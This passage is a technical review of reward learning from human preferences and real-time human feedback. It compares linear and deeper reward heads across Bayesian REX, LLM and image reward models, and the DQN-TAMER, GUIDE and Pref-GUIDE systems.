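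Finding w is a convex problem. If z stands for w · d, the second derivative of each comparison's loss with respect to z is P(1 − P), which is always positive. Because z is linear in w, each loss is also convex in w, and so is their sum. Gradient descent therefore cannot get stuck in a local minimum above the lowest value. This guarantee disappears if the encoder is trained too, because z is then no longer linear in all the trained weights.

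There may still be many equally good sets of weights, or no best set. If two features always change by the same amount between the two options being compared, the comparisons determine only the sum of their weights. If some weights get every choice right, doubling them lowers the loss further, so the weights can grow without limit and no set is best. Li, Fan and colleagues prove in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) that a small penalty on large weights leaves exactly one best set. Gradient descent with a small enough step size then reaches it from any starting point.

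Convexity doesn't guarantee fast learning. Fitting a linear model to raw pixels is also a convex problem, but the overlap between screens can make it very slow. The model needs less feedback because it has few weights to learn, not because the problem is convex.

In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) show that a linear reward can be learned from few ranked examples when its features are known. They generated 100 small grid worlds in which the true reward was a weighted sum of four features, and ranked random walks by their true reward. With two ranked walks, the learned policy fell short of the best possible return by 1.78 on average. The shortfall dropped to 0.42 with five walks, 0.02 with ten, and 0.006 with twenty. Conditions were ideal because the ranking contained no mistakes and the model had exactly the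 right features.

### Bayesian REX on Atari games

Brown and colleagues then applied the same method, Bayesian REX, to five Atari games. For each game they had 12 recordings of mediocre play by partly trained agents. They hid the on-screen score but used it, rather than human judgment, to rank the recordings, which gave 66 pairs.

The encoder turned four successive grey frames, each 84 by 84 pixels, into 64 features. Its training combined several tasks:

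- predicting which action came between two frames
- predicting the next features from the current ones and the action
- estimating how far apart in time two frames were
- rebuilding the frames, as an autoencoder does
- predicting which of two clips came from the higher-ranked recording

For all of these except rebuilding the frames, the encoder's features fed into a single linear layer. Brown and colleagues chose this design to encourage features that a weighted sum could use. Deep TAMER's autoencoder was not trained to encourage such features.

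They then froze the encoder and collected a large sample of weights that could plausibly explain the ranking, rather than keeping only the best ones. At each step, the program made a small random change to the current weights. It always accepted a change that made the 66 choices more probable, and sometimes accepted one that made them less probable.

The linear head made this sampling fast. The program could add up each recording's features once and reuse the totals, so scoring all 12 recordings with new weights took 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications. A laptop produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes. An older method, which inferred rewards from unranked demonstrations, would have had to train a new agent for every sample, taking more than ten hours each time.

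Finally, an agent trained on each game for 50 million frames, using the learned reward instead of the score. The table gives the true game scores. For the linear heads, it shows the better of two agents, one trained with the average of the sampled rewards and the other with the most probable reward. T-REX is an earlier method that trained a deep reward network on the same ranked recordings.

| Game | Best recording | Linear head, features learned without the ranking | Linear head, features learned from the ranking only | Linear head, features learned from all tasks | T-REX |
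|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 180 | 4,276 | 5,870 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 367 | 410 | 393 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 0 | 479 | 488 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 683 | 675 | 735 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 396 | 1,482 | 1,119 | 1,033 |

With features from all the tasks, the linear head beat the best recording in all five games and T-REX in three of them. In an earlier version, *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019), all 65 features came from preference training, and the linear head beat the best recording in every game except Seaquest.

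The agent's performance depended on the features. When the encoder learned nothing from the ranking, the agent scored zero in Enduro and did worse than the recordings in Beam Rider, even though the head had the same form and learned from the same 66 pairs. In the successful versions, the ranking had already influenced the features before the program fitted the final weights. The other features may have lacked something important, or 66 pairs may have been too few to find the right weights for them.

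Those 66 pairs also contain less information than 66 independent comparisons would, because any weights that order the 11 neighbouring pairs in the ranking correctly also order the other 55 correctly. The program had to determine 64 weights, so very different rewards could fit the ranking.

In Beam Rider, better play usually lasted longer, so a reward for survival alone could also explain the ranking. An agent that did nothing kept the game going for 99,994 steps and scored no points, but the sampled rewards gave it an average total of 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best genuine player in the test. The idle agent's total varied widely across the samples, and 5 per cent of them put it at about −1,557 or lower. A researcher can treat such a wide spread as a sign not to trust the average.

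The warning did not appear in Seaquest, where an idle agent looked good even by this cautious measure until Brown and colleagues added a recording of idle play to the ranking. That fixed the problem without any change to the features or the form of the head, so it was a generalisation error.

### Linear heads on encoders that also learn

Large language models made the same construction common for text. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, examined Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which passes a prompt and a response through 32 layers and then computes a weighted sum of 4,096 numbers plus a constant. ArmoRM computes 19 linear scores for different qualities, and a separate network sets the weight of each score according to the prompt. Skywork and ArmoRM scored the right response higher in 93.5 and 94.2 per cent of a set of test pairs, respectively.

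Only the last step of the Skywork model is linear. Everything before it is a deep network, so the reward can depend on words in complicated ways. The linear head let Nadaf split each reward exactly into contributions from the parts of the network, but this does not make the model as a whole easy to understand. A part's contribution did not predict how much the reward changed when Nadaf replaced that part's output with its output for the other response. The average rank correlation was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM.

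Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, tested whether a more complex head works better. They built reward models on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a network that processes images and text, and trained them on about 200,000 existing preference pairs. The scores are the percentage of the time each model picked the preferred response on two benchmarks. The activation is the nonlinear function between layers.

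| Layers in the head | Activation | VL-RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 71.2 | 87.1 |
| 2 | None | 71.7 | 90.0 |
| 2 | Tanh | 74.8 | 90.1 |
| 2 | SiLU | 76.5 | 92.9 |
| 3 | SiLU | 71.4 | 90.6 |
| 4 | SiLU | 69.1 | 88.2 |
| 5 | SiLU | 73.5 | 88.8 |

The four-layer head did worse than the one-layer linear head on VL-RewardBench, although Zhang and colleagues write that the one-layer head gave the worst results. Their claim is true of the second benchmark. The two-layer head in the second row is also linear, because two layers with no activation between them amount to a single weighted sum. The first two heads can therefore represent exactly the same rewards, so the 2.9-point difference between them on MM-RLHF-RewardBench must come from training.

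The results for larger heads support the same conclusion. A four-layer head should be able to represent at least roughly what a two-layer head can, but with the same activation it scored 7.4 points lower on VL-RewardBench. The best head beat the one-layer head by only 5.3 points. Zhang and colleagues also chose the best of seven heads by their scores on these benchmarks, which tends to exaggerate the winner's lead. Their experiment is a good reason to try a two-layer head with SiLU, but it is weak evidence that a linear head cannot represent people's preferences.

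The training loss covers all of the reward model's parameters, so the backbone, the large network below the head, could presumably learn the nonlinear computation that a deeper head would otherwise do. A frozen backbone cannot learn this, so it is a harder test for a linear head.

### Linear heads on frozen encoders

Li and colleagues kept the whole backbone frozen, using Qwen3-VL, a newer model from the same family. They averaged the features from one of its middle layers over the words of a response, and the head computed a weighted sum of these averages. For the smallest model, with about 2 billion parameters, training adjusted only 2,048 weights.

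A program made each training pair by damaging a caption from the web, for example by changing a red fence to a blue one or replacing the end with part of another caption. The head learned to score the original higher, without any human labels. Li and colleagues did use a labelled benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench, to choose which layer to read. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the layer six below the top beat the last layer by 5.8 points on the benchmark's main categories.

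On VL-RewardBench, which played no part in that choice, the head on the largest model scored 72.4 per cent, compared with 65.8 for OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. The head on the smallest model scored 66.9. The same model without a trained head, rating each response by the probability it assigned to the text, scored 56.9. So a weighted sum of frozen features can work well for judging responses to images.

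However, the backbone contained information that the head could not use. On a third benchmark, the largest model's head averaged 59.9 per cent, but the same model scored 64.6 when it compared the responses and wrote out a verdict. The heads also picked up response length as an irrelevant cue. In a category that depends heavily on length, the smallest model scored 99.8 per cent and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 18.7 with the same training method, because one head gave higher rewards to short responses and the other to long ones.

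The choice of training pairs also made a large difference. Li and colleagues compared 15,000 damaged captions with 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, a dataset in which AI models had judged the responses. All the results are for the smallest model, in per cent:

| Training pairs | Backbone | New pairs of the same kind | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged captions | Frozen | 92 | 68.2 | 67.9 |
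| RLAIF-V | Frozen | 55.1 | 57.7 | 66.0 |
| RLAIF-V | Trained | 63.7 | 68.6 | 73.5 |

On new RLAIF-V pairs, the frozen model did little better than guessing. This is more likely because a weighted sum of the frozen features captures little of what separates those pairs than because the model lacked data or was poorly optimised. It had about seven training pairs per weight, and its training problem was convex. Even the fully trained model got only 63.7 per cent right, which suggests that the pairs are hard or their labels inconsistent. Part of the trained model's lead on VL-RewardBench may come from familiarity with the data, since 326 of the benchmark's 1,247 pairs overlap with RLAIF-V. Without those pairs, the frozen model scores 67.2 and the trained one 72.7.

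A head that scored well on a benchmark could still fail to pick the best of a model's own outputs. Li and colleagues had Qwen3-VL write 16 captions for each image and used a head to choose one. On one set of images, 34.6 per cent of the smallest model's default captions mentioned an object that wasn't there. When a head trained on damaged captions chose from the 16, the figure was 37.6 per cent, although perfect choices would have lowered it to 6.6 per cent.

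They then trained a new head on 3,462 pairs of the models' own outputs, which automatic checks had labelled right or wrong. The new head reduced the figure to 31.2 per cent, but its score on VL-RewardBench fell to 61.5. It was still a weighted sum, so the improvement came from training it on the kind of choice it would face. The same checking method supplied many of the training labels and measured the result, so the experiment shows fewer invented objects but not necessarily better captions.

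Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DiT-Reward*, used an image generator as the encoder. They fed a prompt and a finished image into Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which has about 8 billion parameters, and averaged the features from several layers over all positions in the image. The training data were existing human choices between images made from the same prompt. They trained one version with the generator frozen and one in which it could change:

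| Benchmark | Generator frozen | Generator trained |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 57.5 | 67.0 |
| PickScore | 60.9 | 66.7 |
| HPDv2 | 78.0 | 85.6 |
| HPDv3 | 72.3 | 77.6 |

Yang and colleagues describe their "lightweight" head as a multi-layer perceptron, a small network with hidden layers, with about 10 million parameters. A linear head would need only 9,728 weights and a constant, because four layers supply 2,432 features each in their default design. Since their head is not linear, we can't tell from their results how well a weighted sum would do. Training the generator added between 5.3 and 9.5 points, so the head's hidden layers did not make up for a frozen encoder.

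Even with its features frozen, the large generator came within 2 points of a fully trained one with 2.5 billion parameters on all four benchmarks, and beat it on HPDv3. As in Qwen3-VL, accuracy peaked before the last layers. When Yang and colleagues used features from one layer at a time, accuracy on HPDv3 rose from 58.7 per cent at the first layer to 72.0 per cent at layer 24 of 38, then declined.

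### Why the results differ

These experiments seem to disagree about linear heads because they varied different things:

| Study | Encoder | Head | Training pairs | Did the pairs also train the encoder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Small network, 64 features | Linear | 66, ranked by game score | Yes, before freezing |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-VL, middle layer | Linear | Mostly damaged captions | No, except in one comparison |
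| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | One to five layers | About 200,000 preference pairs | Presumably |
| Yang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Multi-layer | Human choices between images | In one of two versions |

Only Zhang and colleagues compared heads of different depths on the same backbone, and their results depended on training as well as on what each head could represent. Li and colleagues' linear head worked partly because their captions differed in facts the backbone already recognised. The large gains in the experiments with RLAIF-V and image generators came from changing the encoder.

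None of the heads learned from a person pressing keys while watching an agent. Someone comparing two finished images has time to look at both, and no delayed reward has to be divided among recent actions. The labels also stay the same during training, whereas a live trainer may change her standards. A linear head that works with stored comparisons might therefore fail with real-time reward, even if its features are good enough.

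### What a linear head cannot recover

If an encoder gives two screens the same features, every head, with or without hidden layers, gives them the same reward. Suppose an encoder for Bowling records where the bowler stands and which pins are up, but not the ball. The trainer gives +1 to a screen where the ball is heading for the pins and −1 to one where it is about to miss. If everything else is the same, the best prediction under squared error is 0 for both, however much feedback the model receives.

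An autoencoder can easily cause this problem, because leaving out a small ball barely affects its pixel error. Brown and colleagues saw a possible case in Space Invaders, where their decoder's reconstructions showed the enemy ships but not the player's ship. They thought the features probably still encoded the player's ship, since another training task was to predict the player's actions. An object missing from the reconstruction therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the encoder discarded it.

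Averaging can also weaken information. If a small object changes the features at only one of 1,000 positions in an image, its effect on the average is a thousandth of its effect at that position. Less information is lost if earlier layers have already spread it to other positions.

Sometimes the information is present but a weighted sum cannot use it, as with the two heights in the same-height game. A researcher can test for both problems by training two networks, one linear and one deeper, to predict the ball's position from the frozen features. If the linear network succeeds, the position is available to a linear reward head. If only the deeper one succeeds, the encoder has kept the position in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. If neither succeeds with plenty of labelled screens, the encoder has probably discarded it. Even when the position is available, the reward may depend on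 it nonlinearly.

People can also help build the missing features. In *Context Matters* (2025), Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu consider a robot that should keep away from a stove only when the stove is hot. A weighted sum of distance and heat cannot express this, because the effect of distance depends on the heat. Their method shows a person two situations and asks in which the robot better respects the stove. The method then trains a small network on the answers to compute a new feature that combines distance and heat, which a linear reward can weight.

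In tests with simulated users, this method needed about a tenth as many preference questions as methods that learned all the features together. The robot's state was a list of 23 numbers rather than an image. The simulated users' true rewards were weighted sums of this kind of feature, which favoured the method. Twelve people also used the method to teach a robot their own preferences. Like the reward models for images, it learned from answers to prepared comparisons.

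## DQN-TAMER, GUIDE and Pref-GUIDE: real-time human reward with deep networks

A person watching an agent live gives late, patchy and changeable signals, and deep reward models have to learn from them just as linear ones do. DQN-TAMER, GUIDE and Pref-GUIDE, three systems built between 2018 and 2025, train neural networks on these signals. All three also use environmental reward, as Knox and Stone's earlier TAMER+RL did.

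### Why add environmental reward

In 2010, Knox and Stone argued that human reward and environment reward compensate for each other's weaknesses. A chess program that gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other move learns almost nothing from a single move, but its reward defines winning correctly. A person can judge a move at once, but people make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards. TAMER+RL was meant to combine TAMER's fast early learning with the better final performance of agents that learn from the environment.

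In 2012, Knox and Stone compared ways of combining predicted human reward with environmental reward on a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. Adding the two rewards made no significant difference, even at the best weight they tried. The method that had worked best in Mountain Car, which uses the prediction only to influence the agent's choice of action, worked well again. This method affects behaviour immediately and still lets the agent learn accurate values from what happens next, whereas changing the reward affects behaviour only indirectly and also changes the agent's objective.

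Another version let the trainer step in at any time. The agent gave more weight to its prediction of her reward in situations like those she had recently judged, and this weight faded when she stopped giving feedback. These agents did better than Sarsa alone, but each condition had only three runs, all trained by one of the researchers.

### DQN-TAMER

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, used the same kind of push with two neural networks. One learns Q̂(s,a), the expected environmental reward, by the DQN method. The other learns Ĥ(s,a), the person's feedback, by the Deep TAMER method. The networks learn separately, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest value of

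α_q Q̂(s,a) + α_h Ĥ(s,a)

Both weights start at 1. The agent then multiplies α_h by 0.9999 at every step, which halves it about every 6,900 steps. Suppose Q̂ is 0.5 for left and 0.6 for right, while Ĥ is 0.8 for left and −0.8 for right. At first the agent goes left, because the totals are 1.3 for left and −0.2 for right. After about 30,000 steps, α_h is 0.05, the totals are 0.54 and 0.56, and the agent goes right. The agent can therefore recover if the person's feedback about this choice was wrong.

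Arakawa and colleagues tested the method with simulated trainers instead of people so they could control the flaws in the feedback. In an 8-by-8 maze, the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.01 for each step. The simulated trainer gave +1 when the agent moved closer to the goal and −1 otherwise. In a second task, Taxi, the agent had to pick up a passenger and take them to a destination.

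To simulate reaction time, the program delivered 30 per cent of its signals at once, 60 per cent one step late and 10 per cent two steps late. The agents had no access to these figures and treated the three delays as equally likely. Without delays, a DQN agent that added each signal to the environmental reward on arrival beat plain DQN. With delays, it no longer did, as 70 per cent of the signals arrived after it had taken another action.

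Missing feedback slowed every method that learned from feedback, and it hurt Deep TAMER most. In another test, the trainer left after 30 attempts at the task. Deep TAMER then stopped improving because it had no other source of information, while DQN-TAMER kept learning from the environment and did best. Each result is an average over 30 runs, excluding the extreme ones.

These experiments give little evidence about whether the reward model needed to be a neural network. In one version of the maze, the agent saw only its own coordinates. If the goal stays in the same place, a linear model with one weight for each of the four actions in each of the 64 squares can match the simulated trainer exactly. In the other version, the agent saw only the eight squares around it. Two places with the same surroundings look identical to the agent even if the goal is east of one and west of the other, so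 neither a linear model nor a deep network can match the trainer in both places.

### Feedback from faces

Arakawa and colleagues tested wrong feedback only in a demonstration with a small robot car, not in the simulations. A camera filmed a person's face, and a neural network sorted the expression into one of eight categories. "Happy" counted as +1, and anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness counted as −1. The network got the sign wrong about 15 per cent of the time, and the car still learned its way through a maze. The demonstration didn't test any other method for comparison, so it does not show that combining two networks made the car robust.

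Errors of this size need not be serious if they are random. When 15 per cent of signals have the wrong sign, an action whose correct signal is +1 receives an average of 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7, and one whose correct signal is −1 receives an average of −0.7. The predictions shrink towards zero, but their order stays the same. The agent does need more signals to be sure of that order, and the number rises steeply with the error rate. When 34 per cent are wrong, the average drops to 0.32, and the agent needs roughly eight times as many signals as at 15 per cent to find the sign of an action's value with equal confidence.

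A much larger experiment had error rates in this range. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, had 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam train a TAMER agent to play a version of Super Mario Bros, and analysed the data of 498. The agents learned from key presses while cameras recorded the trainers' faces. A neural network then predicted from two seconds of video whether each press had been positive or negative, for people it had not seen in training. Its accuracy was 66 per cent for trainers who used only the keys, and 78 per cent for those who could compare their scores with their companions' and believed that the agent also read their expressions.

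Li and colleagues then retrained the agents from the recordings, using the network's guesses in place of the key presses. In three of the four groups, the agents did barely better than with random feedback. In the group with the highest accuracy, the agents scored about 10 points, compared with about 20 when every sign was correct. Systematic errors may be part of the problem. If a trainer frowns when concentrating, the network may misread her every time, and more feedback from her will not correct the mistake. The method also replayed games shaped by other feedback, so the retrained agents never received a response to their own behaviour.

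*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) uses brain signals instead of the camera. A small convolutional network turns them into a reward for the controller of a simulated or real robot. The signals came from an existing dataset, so this system too has not yet learned from a person's live reactions to its own behaviour.

### GUIDE

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) reduces the trainer's effort by making deliberate feedback easier to give, rather than by reading faces. The trainer moves the mouse pointer up and down in a window next to the game, and its position gives a score between −1 and 1, which lets the trainer express mild approval. The agent reads the score at every decision, so the trainer never has to decide when to press a key.

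A constant stream of scores also simplifies credit assignment. GUIDE pairs each score with the action taken a fixed time earlier, 2 seconds in a bowling game and 1 second in the other tasks. The researchers chose these delays by trying the system themselves. If a trainer reacts more slowly or quickly than they did, GUIDE will pair her scores with the wrong actions.

GUIDE then adds the score to the environmental reward:

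r = r_human + r_environment

DDPG, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, learns from the sum with a discount factor of 0.99. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the central theoretical contribution of research on TAMER and its successors is the recognition that human feedback is not an ordinary task reward. GUIDE still treats the feedback as an ordinary task reward. The sum is the kind of combination that Knox and Stone had found less effective than using feedback to influence the choice of action.

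The tasks limited the risk that the agent would loop to collect praise. In *Find Treasure*, the agent searches a maze, receives 10 for reaching the treasure and loses 1 at every step. A human score can add at most 1, so no step before the end can earn a positive total, and the agent gains nothing by walking in circles. *Hide-and-Seek*, in which the agent chases a program-controlled opponent through a maze, has the same rewards. Bowling always ends after ten rolls. In a task without a time penalty or a fixed length, the agent could still fall into the loops that Knox and Stone found.

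The agent received images in all three tasks. In the mazes, the images showed only the areas it had already explored, and it received three successive frames at a time. A network with three convolutional layers turned the images into features, and other three-layer networks used those features to choose actions, estimate future reward and predict the trainer's score.

The last of these networks learns to predict the person's score while she is scoring the agent, as TAMER's reward model does. One in five attempts is held out from its training to check that it is not merely memorising. After the person leaves, the agent continues to train on the predicted scores.

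Fifty people with no experience of the system each gave 10 minutes of feedback per task, and the agents then trained for another 10 minutes with feedback from a learned model in place of the person. In Bowling, all the methods performed about equally well. In the mazes, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 per cent higher than that of DDPG without human feedback, and it reached DDPG's final level in half the time. The guided agents also explored the maze faster after two minutes of feedback, although DDPG later caught up in exploration.

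GUIDE also beat a version of Deep TAMER that Zhang and colleagues had extended to continuous actions, by up to 40 percentage points averaged over all 50 trainers. That comparison does not show how much the continuous scores helped, because the systems differed in at least three ways: the Deep TAMER agent received separate positive and negative signals, used no environmental reward and considered only the next action. The researchers also did not measure how much the stand-in contributed. They displayed its predictions on new attempts and judged that they looked sensible.

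Before the sessions, each participant took six short tests, such as predicting where a moving ball would be after a second or picking out a shape that could not be rotated to match another. People who scored higher trained better agents, and the two shape-matching tests were the best predictors. Zhang and colleagues therefore reported separately on the 15 highest scorers, whose agents came closer to the results of a reward that experts had designed by hand.

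### Scores that drift

In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) suspected that the stand-in was learning from scores whose meaning had changed during the session. A trainer may reward any attempt to explore at the start and expect purposeful behaviour later. To check, they used an existing image encoder to find similar-looking pieces of behaviour in the recordings from GUIDE's 50 trainers. Similar pieces often had very different scores. Some pairs at least 100 steps apart looked nearly identical, yet the trainer had approved of one and disapproved of the other. The pattern was clearer in the mazes than in Bowling.

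This shows that the scores were inconsistent, but not why. Trainers may have changed their standards or lost concentration, or the encoder may have missed a small detail that mattered to them. The Mario experiment is more direct evidence that trainers change what they want. Many first taught Mario to run to the right, which finishes the level and earns 100 points. Later they tried to teach him other things, such as collecting mushrooms, which earned nothing. The agents' game scores rose early and then fell, although the agents were partly doing what their trainers now asked.

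Drift is harder to deal with than random error, because it can reverse the order of two behaviours even when the trainer never changes her mind about which is better. Suppose a trainer always scores exploring 0.5 higher than standing still, but marks everything 0.8 lower in the second half of the session. The agent mostly stands still at first and mostly explores later:

| Behaviour | Score in first half | Times seen | Score in second half | Times seen | Average |
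|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0.1 | 90 | −0.7 | 10 | 0.02 |
| Exploring | 0.6 | 10 | −0.2 | 90 | −0.12 |

A model that minimises squared error and takes only the behaviour as input will predict these averages, so it will score standing still higher. A deep network and a linear model with one feature per behaviour will make the same mistake. The designer could add time as an input, but the stand-in would then have to predict scores for times after the trainer had left, and it has no data for those times.

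### From scores to comparisons

Pref-GUIDE avoids the mistake in the table by comparing scores only with others from the same few seconds. It works as follows:

1. It takes ten successive scores, which cover 5 seconds, together with the short piece of behaviour that each score refers to.
2. It forms all 45 possible pairs from the ten.
3. In each pair, it marks the behaviour with the higher score as preferred. If the scores differ by less than 5 per cent of the full range, or 0.1, it records a tie.
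4. It moves the window forward by one score and repeats the process to the end of the session.
5. It trains a reward model on the pairs with the logistic formula for preferences, counting a tie as a probability of 0.5.

With scores of 0.62, 0.55 and 0.10, for instance, the first two behaviours tie and both beat the third. If the trainer had scored all three 0.8 lower, the pairs would be the same. Ten minutes of feedback contain about 1,200 scores, which give about 10,800 different pairs. The pairs add no new judgments, but they leave out the trainer's general generosity, which can mislead the model.

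They also leave out useful information. A large difference in scores counts the same as one just above the margin, and the method never directly compares behaviours that occurred minutes apart. Pref-GUIDE corrects for a trainer who becomes stricter, but not for one who changes her goal. If her preferences reverse, the early and late pairs contradict each other, and the fitted model is again a compromise between them.

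Ji and Chen took the agents saved when GUIDE's trainers stopped and continued training them for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in the mazes. With feedback from the 15 trainers who did best on the tests, the agents did significantly better on all three tasks than agents that used GUIDE's regression. With feedback from all 50 trainers, the new method fell slightly behind GUIDE in *Find Treasure*. Ji and Chen show these results as learning curves and don't state the size of the gains.

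Both methods learned from the same recorded scores and used a trained model to replace the person, so the improvement among the 15 trainers came from how the method interpreted the scores. Agents did worse when the method compared scores from across the session instead of within a short window. Random errors would affect near and distant comparisons about equally, so this result supports the idea that the trainers' standards drifted. Agents also did worse without the margin for ties, as they would if small differences in the pointer's position were mostly noise.

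### Pooling fifty trainers

Comparisons cannot correct for a trainer whose scores are unreliable from one second to the next, so Ji and Chen combined results across trainers. They trained a separate reward model for each of the 50 people, used every model to rank the same pair of behaviours, and recorded the share that ranked each one higher, counting a tie as half. If 35 models rank A higher, 10 rank B higher and 5 give a tie, A gets (35 + 2.5)/50 = 0.75. They then trained a final reward model on these shares, so that a narrow majority counts as weaker evidence than a unanimous result.

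This version did best on all three tasks, whether Ji and Chen counted all the trainers or only the top 15. In both mazes it also beat a reward hand-designed by experts, which Zhang and colleagues had regarded as an upper limit on what human feedback could achieve. That reward encouraged the agent to explore until the target came into view and then to get closer to it.

Voting takes far more human effort than the other methods. It uses 10 minutes from each of 50 people, more than eight hours in total, while a GUIDE agent learns from one person's 10 minutes. To see whether the extra data alone explained the gain, Ji and Chen trained a single model on everyone's comparisons. That model did better than voting in Bowling but worse in the two mazes. So the extra data was enough in the simplest task, but in the others, how the method handled disagreement mattered.

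Models of low-scoring trainers voted with the majority almost as often as models of the other trainers. The top 15 and bottom 15 trainers each made up 30 per cent of the group. Depending on the task, the top 15 supplied between 29.9 and 31.0 per cent of the winning votes, and the bottom 15 supplied between 29.0 and 30.0 per cent. Either the low-scoring trainers' feedback was not much worse, or there were differences that did not show up in the votes but mattered when an agent had to rely on one person.

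Voting assumes all the trainers want the same thing, which is reasonable when the task is to find a treasure. It would not suit Cobot, whose users disagreed about whether roll calls were fun, because a majority vote would have imposed the most popular taste on everyone.

### Richer signals and the missing linear model

Scores give an agent little information, even when they are perfectly consistent. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) compared scores with directional feedback such as "more to the left", using programs as trainers. Agents that received scores needed about five times as many labels to learn a billiards game equally fast, and almost ten times as many to reach the same performance when steering a simulated four-legged robot. The programs' labels had none of the noise and drift of human scores, so the gap came from how much information each label gave the agent.

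None of these experiments includes a linear reward model as a control. Arakawa and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Ji and Chen all compared neural networks with one another. Knox and Stone used a linear model for Mountain Car and nearest neighbours for the pole, but never both on the same task. Li and colleagues came closest to the original TAMER with a model tree, which divides the situations in the game into groups and fits a separate linear function to each. They did not test it against a single linear function.

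The recordings of GUIDE's 50 trainers would make such a test fairly easy to run. A researcher could freeze the image encoder, put either a linear head or a three-layer head on its features, and train each head once on the raw scores and once on the comparisons. All four agents would then continue training from the same starting point. If the linear head trained on comparisons did better than the three-layer head trained on raw scores, interpreting the trainer's feedback correctly would matter more in these tasks than adding layers.
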